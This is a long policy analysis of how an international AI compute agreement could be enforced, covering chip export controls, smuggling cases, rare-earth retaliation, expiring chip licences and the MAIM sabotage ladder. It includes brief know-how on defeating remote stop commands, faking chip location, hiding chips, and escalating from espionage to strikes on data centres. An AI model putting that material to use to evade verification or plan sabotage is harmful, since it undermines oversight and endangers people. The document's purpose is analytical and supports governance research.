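Fines on companies that break the rules have been large but slow. In April 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of foreign-made drives covered by the direct product rule. The sales had ended in September 2021. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on them. Even with fines of twice the profit, such sales would still be profitable on average if the authorities caught fewer than half of them. In July 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million.

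Prosecutors have also pursued smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's low estimate of the number smuggled. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips.

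Chips can reach restricted buyers even when suppliers try to comply. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei. According to Hindustan Times, people familiar with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, said it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to reach China. The Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist by mid-November 2026, when Singh reported criticism of that decision in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

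In all these cases the American government acted against sellers and middlemen. It penalised China itself by denying it the chips, and smuggling reduced the effect of that penalty.

### The licensed H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January. Nvidia could ship to China at most half the volume it shipped to American customers for domestic use, and laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first. The chips therefore passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

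The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China then held most of the chips back. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, but gave no reason.

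The chips in Hong Kong would have raised the compute inside China by almost a third, based on the figures given earlier. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and reportedly also worried that chips that had passed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*). A treaty that offered China supervised American chips as a reward for joining would have to overcome the same suspicion.

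### Rented chips and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in Southeast Asia. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. On 16 November BIS announced a rule to stop most of these rentals, which took effect three days later.

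A company now needs an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, a figure The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. At the training speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶.

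The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also apply to chips a foreign data centre already owns, because the owner needs a new licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Owners already renting above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. BIS maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as surprising.

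The US government has also threatened the host countries. BIS may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion, or make it harder for that country to get American technology, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The parties to a compute agreement could make the same threat against a non-party that hosted a forbidden training run. It would probably work on Malaysia or Thailand, which have no other source of comparable chips.

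Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, Eastland reports. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would have the administration negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then impose American rules on those that refused. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or a similar check on exported chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had worked on the texts but had not endorsed the bills.

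### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told reporters for the Hindustan Times article that research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly for lack of compute. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read so that it could use more chips for training. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the compute of the largest in the United States.

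Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls will largely fail to hold China back, because smugglers evade them, developers find ways to train good models with less compute, and a country can benefit more from using ordinary models well than from having the best one. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a far lower price than its American rivals. But efficient methods also help developers that have more chips, and DeepSeek has since run short of chips, which suggests that it still needs them despite its efficiency. Singh reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. If so, weak enforcement may explain those models as much as clever engineering does.

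Neither side gives a good estimate of what China would have achieved without the controls, but a rough one is possible. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had usually provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, about twice China's present share of the world's AI compute. If China had kept buying at the old rate, it might now have twice as much compute. The Institute for Progress's figures for the American lead imply that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of progress, of which Chinese laboratories recover about half by copying American models. The chip controls would then account for a little under two months of the six-and-a-half-month lead.

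This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out the controls on chipmaking machines, which have probably mattered more. With EUV machines, Chinese factories might by now be making far better chips. Still, the estimate makes the dispute look less stark, because the controls seem to have cut China's compute a great deal and its progress in models much less. A government using them against a breakout would care mostly about the effect on models.

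### China as the punisher

China's strongest source of leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use in some specialised chips. In December 2024 China banned exports of both to the United States, one day after BIS published its new chip rules.

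In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, Ford had to shut a factory in Chicago because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The United States retaliated in May by stopping sales of chip design software to China, and lifted that ban in early July after China agreed to resume rare-earth exports. Each government thus hurt the other by withholding exports, and both agreed to resume them within about three months.

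China went much further on 9 October. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods that contained more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material or were made with Chinese mining or refining technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. This closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

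Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce that both governments could present as a success. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China's controls moved Washington faster than most other penalties in this history, and China imposed them without a tribunal or coalition.

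The truce has barely survived into December 2026. In November China extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, when the truce expires. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China also suspended the gallium and germanium ban until 27 January. The April 2025 licences remain, as does a ban on selling controlled goods to the American military. Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs figures cited by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. American officials complain that China has not kept all its promises.

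New disputes keep testing the truce. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with its rule on rented chips (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It still extended the gallium suspension a week later. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess factory capacity. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

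### What happened to the Netherlands

A third country takes a risk when it acts against a Chinese company, as the Netherlands found in 2025. Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents and go into almost every car. On 29 September the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, which brought in Nexperia because Wingtech was already listed. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared losing technology and production to China. A week later, a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

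On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips. By the end of the month Honda had cut production in North America. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. But court papers show that American officials had told his ministry in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption from the blacklist.

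Talks in Busan, which did not include the Dutch, eased the standoff. China began to exempt some Nexperia exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The dispute over control of the company continued.

If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying or servicing Chinese factories because China had broken a compute agreement, it could expect a harsher reply from Beijing than it got for moving against one maker of cheap chips. Beijing would also have a good reason to single out the Netherlands, in the hope of dividing the supplier countries. An agreement could have other members promise beforehand to share scarce parts and cover some of the losses. Without such a promise, a supplier government would have to rely on Washington to protect its interests in a later deal with Beijing.

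### Cutting off access to models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves in a letter to Anthropic. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had ordered it to suspend access to its two newest models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered the company's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

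Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. According to its statement in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way to bypass one model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it obeyed at once.

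A cut-off like this takes effect within hours, far faster than a halt in chip deliveries. It would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory's own models, but it would make American models harder to copy. In Gan's model of a US–China pause, slower copying would give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout.

The cut-off would be incomplete, because Chinese users could work through foreign companies or false accounts. It would also cost the United States a lot if the company had to shut out its American customers too. China could not cut off American users from models whose weights anyone can already download.

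### Using a cut-off to enforce a treaty

Halting chip sales to a country slows the growth of its compute but leaves the chips it already has running. Suppose China's compute would normally double in a year, with half of the new chips coming from abroad. If every foreign supplier stopped deliveries on the day of a violation, China would have about 8 per cent less compute after three months than it would have had otherwise, and 25 per cent less after a year. It would still have more compute than on the day of the violation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 5 per cent of the chips now in China for one month.

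Stopping the rental of chips abroad works much faster. If rented chips provide a quarter of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimates, their owners could cut it off in a day. Withholding servicing falls between the two in speed. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a factory's output would start to fall within months if foreign engineers stopped coming. An early version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require them to get American permission.

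All of these penalties will weaken as China's own industry grows. DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If that succeeds, Chinese laboratories will have less to fear from a cut-off. The controls may be speeding up that industry's growth, since Chinese companies have more reason to buy Huawei's chips when they can't get Nvidia's. But Huawei can't yet make enough chips, and the equipment controls will probably keep supplies short for some years.

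A more immediate difficulty is that the United States has already imposed most of these penalties. China can't legally buy Blackwell chips or EUV machines now, and since November its companies have been able to rent very little advanced compute. If China signed an agreement next year and then broke it, Washington would have few chips left to withhold. To give China something to lose, the United States and its allies would have to ease some controls when China joined and restore them if it cheated.

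Access to rented chips would be a safer reward than chip sales, because a violator could not keep it. China's angry response to the November rule suggests that Beijing values this access, even though it held back the H200s. BIS could license rentals in Malaysia or Texas under its existing rules and cancel the licences after a violation. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, its ban on Blackwell sales and its limits on foreign access could stop the president from offering some of these rewards without Congress's approval.

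Restoring controls would also meet opposition at home. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that got an earlier restriction, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. The Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Companies earning billions from licensed sales under a treaty would have a strong incentive to argue that the evidence of a Chinese violation was too weak.

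The rare-earth truce offers a partial solution, because China suspends its controls for a fixed period and the controls return if it does nothing. Chip licences under a treaty could similarly last two months and lapse unless inspectors confirmed that they had full access. A company lobbying against the penalty would then have to persuade the government to act, which is harder than persuading it to wait. But Washington and Beijing have also tied the truce to soybeans, aircraft engines and tariffs. If they tied chip licences to the same bargain, China could lose its chips over a tariff dispute even if it had kept all its promises about AI, so it would have less reason to keep them.

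### Who could withhold chips from the United States?

Taiwan could do the most damage to the United States. If TSMC stopped supplying American companies, Nvidia would soon run short of new chips, since TSMC's Arizona factory makes only a fraction of what Nvidia needs. But Taiwan would risk losing American protection, and TSMC would lose the North American customers who provide about three-quarters of its revenue. South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, which would delay new AI chips within weeks, but it relies on American troops, and the American company Micron also makes this memory. The Netherlands could stop ASML's sales of chipmaking machines, which would hurt new American factories, but the United States could withhold the light sources those machines need.

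Even a complete halt would leave American laboratories with the chips they already have. If the American total stopped growing and China's, about a seventh as large, doubled every year, China would take nearly three years to catch up. An American company that had broken the agreement could finish many training runs in that time.

China could not do much to American AI by withholding chips, so it would have to put pressure on the rest of the American economy. Losing rare earths would stop car factories and arms production long before it affected American data centres. In 2025 this pressure was enough to make Washington negotiate over trade. But an American president who believed that a secret project was about to win a decisive lead might accept idle car factories for a few months.

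China's leverage from rare earths is weakening too. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that it could expand its magnet production. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China could still do serious harm for now by withholding exports. But it has already cut off the American military and used the threat of withholding in tariff negotiations, so it has less left to withhold to enforce an AI treaty.

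## AI chips that need permission to run

If other countries stop selling chips to a violator, it can still use the chips it already owns. Researchers have proposed controlling those chips without bombing them, through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that report on, limit or stop its use. If an AI chip needed regular permission from several governments to keep running, those governments could penalise a violator by not renewing the permission.

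### A guard processor beside each chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set out the most developed proposal, which they call a flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, and everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through that processor. The second processor could keep signed records of the chip's work and block any work that broke rules stored on it, such as a cap on training compute. If someone forced the enclosure open, sensors would erase the secret key that makes the records credible, and could destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

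The records need not reveal a model or its training data. The processors could combine the records into a single claim, for example that a training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could also compare the total recorded work in a data centre with the most its chips could have done. If the two matched, there would be no spare capacity for a secret run. Such checks partly answer McBride and Thierer, who doubted that any government would give foreigners the access that monitoring requires.

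The chip can check only the computation. If a model searches for flaws in a bank's software, the work looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A cap on compute therefore suits these chips better than a ban on misuse, though a developer could try to evade the cap by training several smaller models and combining them.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two ways a treaty could use these chips. In one, a verification agreement, the chips only supply evidence. If a data centre in Guizhou could not account for a month of its chips' work, the United States would learn of it quickly but would still have to choose a penalty, such as resuming its own development.

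In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden runs, whoever owns them. Their processors accept new rules only with the signatures the parties have agreed on, so a government could not leave the treaty and immediately start training that the rules forbid.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that the verification form would probably be more stable. Their model resembles Gan's. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at *W*. If *p* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins it, cheating does not pay as long as

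W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 per cent, *q* must stay below 74 per cent. This limit is only an illustration, and it would fall to 56 per cent if winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5. Under a verification agreement, *q* might stay near 50 per cent, because the other side could restart as soon as it saw the evidence. Under a ruleset agreement, *q* could be higher, because a government that had secretly found a way round the locks would be racing against a rival whose chips were still locked. That government could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's chips.

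### A licence that expires

Either kind of agreement could also require operating licences for individual chips. For example, a Chinese company with 100,000 chips in a declared data centre might need a new licence for each chip every 90 days, signed by both the US and Chinese governments.

1. While the licence is valid, the chips work normally.
2. On day 30, American inspectors report a forbidden training run, and Washington decides not to sign the next licence.
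3. The chips keep running until day 90.
4. The licence expires, and the processors stop the chips or limit what they can do.

The US government would impose the penalty by withholding the signature that a chip needs to keep running. The owner couldn't produce that signature, but could easily defeat a command to stop by blocking it, since the owner controls the cables into the building. Petrie and colleagues consider permission that expires the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. This method also requires a clock that the owner can't tamper with, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the processor's requirements.

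A 90-day licence is too long, because 100,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in the 60 days between the report and the licence's expiry. With a one-week licence, they could complete at most a quarter of a run. But with licences that short, a week-long failure of the signing system could shut down data centres in both countries.

Licences would be especially useful against hidden chips. A government might claim that some of its chips had been lost or stolen when it had really moved them to a secret site. The other signatories could refuse to license the missing chips, which would then stop working wherever they were. In the earlier example of 10,000 undeclared chips in a smelter, the signatories wouldn't have to find the building or win a vote to inspect it. But this works only for chips made with the licensing mechanism, and the chips that smugglers brought into China through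 2025 don't have it.

A chip need not stop working entirely when its permission expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum set of permitted uses that no government could take away, such as running approved models or doing any work on a small, isolated group of chips. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic software while an AI company lost the ability to train models. But governments could not reliably correct mistakes in these permanent permissions, for instance if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

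A penalty could also slow the chips down instead of shutting them off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one type of memory to an eighth of its normal capacity slowed the reading of a user's prompt by about 80 per cent but hardly affected the writing of the answer. They designed the method to restrain misbehaving AI systems and tested it on models answering prompts, not on training. If training slowed as much, a one-month run would take five months. A party that declared a data centre late might get a milder penalty, such as losing a fifth of the centre's computing speed for a few weeks.

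### Who has to sign

Chips with an expiring licence stop working unless governments agree to renew it, so a veto imposes this penalty, whereas it would block most of the penalties considered so far. If five governments hold keys and renewal needs three signatures, three refusals stop the chips. If renewal needs four signatures, two refusals are enough.

| Signatures needed for renewal | Can the accused keep its own chips running? | Can one rival switch off lawful use? |
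|---|---|---|
| Any one of five governments | Yes, by signing for itself | No |
| Any three of five | Only if two others sign | Only if two others also refuse |
| All five | No | Yes |
| Both the United States and China | No | Yes |
| Any two of the United States, China and an inspection agency | Only if the agency or the rival signs | Only if the agency also refuses |

If a single signature is enough, the licence can't restrain a government that holds a key, because that government can sign for itself. It could still restrain a company or a state without a key. If every key holder must sign, the accused can't protect itself, but neither can an innocent party, because the chip can detect only that a signature is missing, not whether the refusal was justified.

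A two-key arrangement requires two governments to agree, and Plan A's chips would work in much the same way. The arrangement would give Beijing direct power over American compute, which it otherwise lacks. If Washington let China's licences lapse, Beijing could let American licences lapse in return, and the United States would lose far more because it has about seven times as much compute. That might make both governments careful about refusing, but it also gives Washington a strong reason to reject the arrangement.

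The effect of majority rule depends largely on who holds the keys. If the five permanent members of the Security Council held them, the United States, Britain and France could together switch off China's chips, but China and Russia would never have enough votes to switch off America's. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto over the rules. In their basic design, new rules need every signature, but a majority can extend the existing ones, so no single government can threaten to shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

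The last arrangement in the table seems the most promising for licences. Neither power could punish the other on its own, and neither could escape a penalty if the agency found a violation and the other power refused to sign. Together, the two could overrule the agency. But the arrangement would depend on the agency, and Washington and Beijing would fight even harder over who led it than over who led an agency that only wrote reports.

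### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a chip that several governments can license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. It classes off-switches as needing further research, meaning they are plausible but lack a working prototype. It rates approval by several governments lower, as speculative.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 can prove its identity and show that it is running approved basic software, and Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays. The locks should also fit easily on a chip. One design would spread 10,000 of them across it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The hard part is making the protection withstand a government that owns the chip and can study it in a laboratory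 for as long as it likes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that many of the technologies for checking AI agreements had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that insecure chips might need replacing.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in earnest in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adding the security processor to existing machines might be faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then retrofitted.

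Old chips without the mechanism would provide a smaller share of total compute as it grew, but they would still be dangerous. If compute doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the old chips would provide a sixteenth of the total after four years. The roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025 could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a day and a half. Governments would have to retrofit, guard or destroy the old chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this becomes harder as more small buyers acquire chips, and recommends that these buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead.

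### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would create the nearest thing in American law to a hardware-enabled mechanism. It is meant to help find smuggled chips, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would let anyone switch them off.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method for locating a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost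 less than $1 million over several years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing the bill's supporters in the House, reports that it mandates location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a lighter version that does not force companies to adopt location tracking or a remote off-switch, and accepts some of their existing security practices. According to Eastland, the version in the defence package, which Congress has yet to pass, would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

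Nvidia has started tracking chips before any law requires it, although an industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for American audits. This suggests that location checks could spread within months, much sooner than off-switches.

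### Nvidia's summons in Beijing

China reacted with hostility to the possibility of such features. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature.

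Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied within days that the company's chips had kill switches. He wrote that they should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too. Chinese officials went on to discourage companies from buying the H20. The accusation was convenient for Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, so it is hard to tell how much the government really feared a shutdown. But similar suspicions about the H200s a few months later suggest that the concern was at least partly sincere.

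The dispute was over a switch that only Americans would have controlled. A treaty could give China its own key and a part in the design, which might remove some of the objection. But Congress would then have to accept Chinese engineers helping to design the locks on chips in American data centres.

### Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

Letting a licence expire has several advantages over penalties such as bombing a data centre or restarting an AI race. It would take effect within days if the licences were short, it would destroy nothing, and the other governments could undo it by signing a new licence. It would also do the punishing government little harm unless the violator retaliated.

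The first problem with these chips is trust in the manufacturer. Each power would suspect that any processor designed by the other contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that both sides check, or two processors in every enclosure, one from each side, whose outputs must match. They also propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would rise above 99 per cent, though they would still have to recognise the alteration.

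Armed forces would be harder to satisfy. Neither country would run its missile defences on chips that the other could stop, so both would demand an exemption for military data centres. Those are also where a government would most likely put a secret project. Banks and power companies would worry about their chips being stopped too. If China expected the United States to withhold signatures during a crisis over Taiwan, it would have good reason to stockpile unlicensed chips beforehand, which would also violate the agreement.

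Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the mechanism, but they think other countries would have time to react. They might have little time if that country were China. If Huawei's latest chips matched the H100, the chips from one month of its planned 2026 output could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than seven weeks. A licensing system therefore needs inspectors in the chip factories, but a government withdrawing from the agreement would expel them.

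A government that withdrew from the agreement would also keep the licensed chips on its territory. The locks should stop it from using them. That would be a big improvement on the MIRI draft, which leaves out foreign off-switches. But Ansari argues that the realistic standard for such hardware is to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do, not impossible. The risk of detection deters a government only while inspectors are there. After they leave, the locks alone must hold against a state with thousands of chips to practise on, and nobody has shown that they could.

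The locks are much more likely to work against a Gulf state that bought licensed chips for a forbidden project. It has no factory to make replacements and probably no laboratory able to break the locks. If licences lasted one week and needed signatures from both the United States and China, either government could stop the project within seven days by refusing to sign.

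## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

The United States and China could already damage each other's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, proposes using this ability as a deterrent. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang at the time led Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They argue that a great power would rather disable a rival's project than let the rival have sole control of superintelligence. If every power expects a bid for dominance to end in sabotage, none should make one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

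The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker. The resemblance is loose, because under MAIM a government acts before the rival finishes its project instead of retaliating after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists call this kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it is meant to make the rival expect to fail. Deterrence by punishment, such as the threat of sanctions, threatens harm that the rival would suffer even if its forbidden project succeeded.

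### The steps and the conditions

The proposal sets out a ladder of measures, each more severe than the one before:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which the rival may mistake for an accident.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI.

A government would start with the mild steps so that its rival had a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each side know in advance what steps the other would take, and say which projects it would attack. Governments should put big data centres far from cities. They should also let rivals inspect enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, and could eventually add off-switches that both sides control. Hendrycks and Khoja add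 that governments should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage, since rivals could see that as a drastic escalation. The standoff has to last only for some years, until states can build an arrangement they can verify.

It isn't obvious whether this is a forecast or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of the paper they were criticising replied in the comments that it was both. The defender argued that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's projects, and that they should keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

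The threat of sabotage deters a government only if it believes that its rivals would notice its project in time, could damage it enough and would dare to do so. The government must also expect its rivals to leave it alone if it holds back.

### Noticing the project in time

AI improves gradually, so a red line is harder to identify than it is with a missile launch, which is unmistakable. The proposal's best example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard this as the most likely way for a country to turn a lead of a few months into dominance.

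MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is much too close to the danger. A model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research, so a company could cross the line by giving new work to a system it already had. Some researchers think a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months to years, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. But a rival would have less time than that to attack, because its intelligence agency would first have to notice the recursion and then convince the country's leaders.

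A state could also get around the threat gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. If AI systems do slightly more of the research each month, no single month gives a rival a good reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the response is uncertain, while with a rival's AI project it is also uncertain what the project is doing.

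Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, warns that governments can't see rivals' progress well and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but blame the race to superintelligence, which would be just as hard to observe without MAIM. They are right about the cause, but a government that expects to stay hidden still has little reason to fear sabotage.

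MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would delay some of AI's benefits, but it is far easier to show that a building in Guizhou contains 10,000 undeclared chips than to show what a laboratory has been using its programming model for.

### Doing enough damage

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy to damage. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

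MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a training run closely, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved copy. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine, run by different organisations, before anyone switched off the power. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, had also watched tabletop exercises in which players representing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

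Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, gives some support to this view. It was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which MIRI puts at 11 per cent of those it could have hit.

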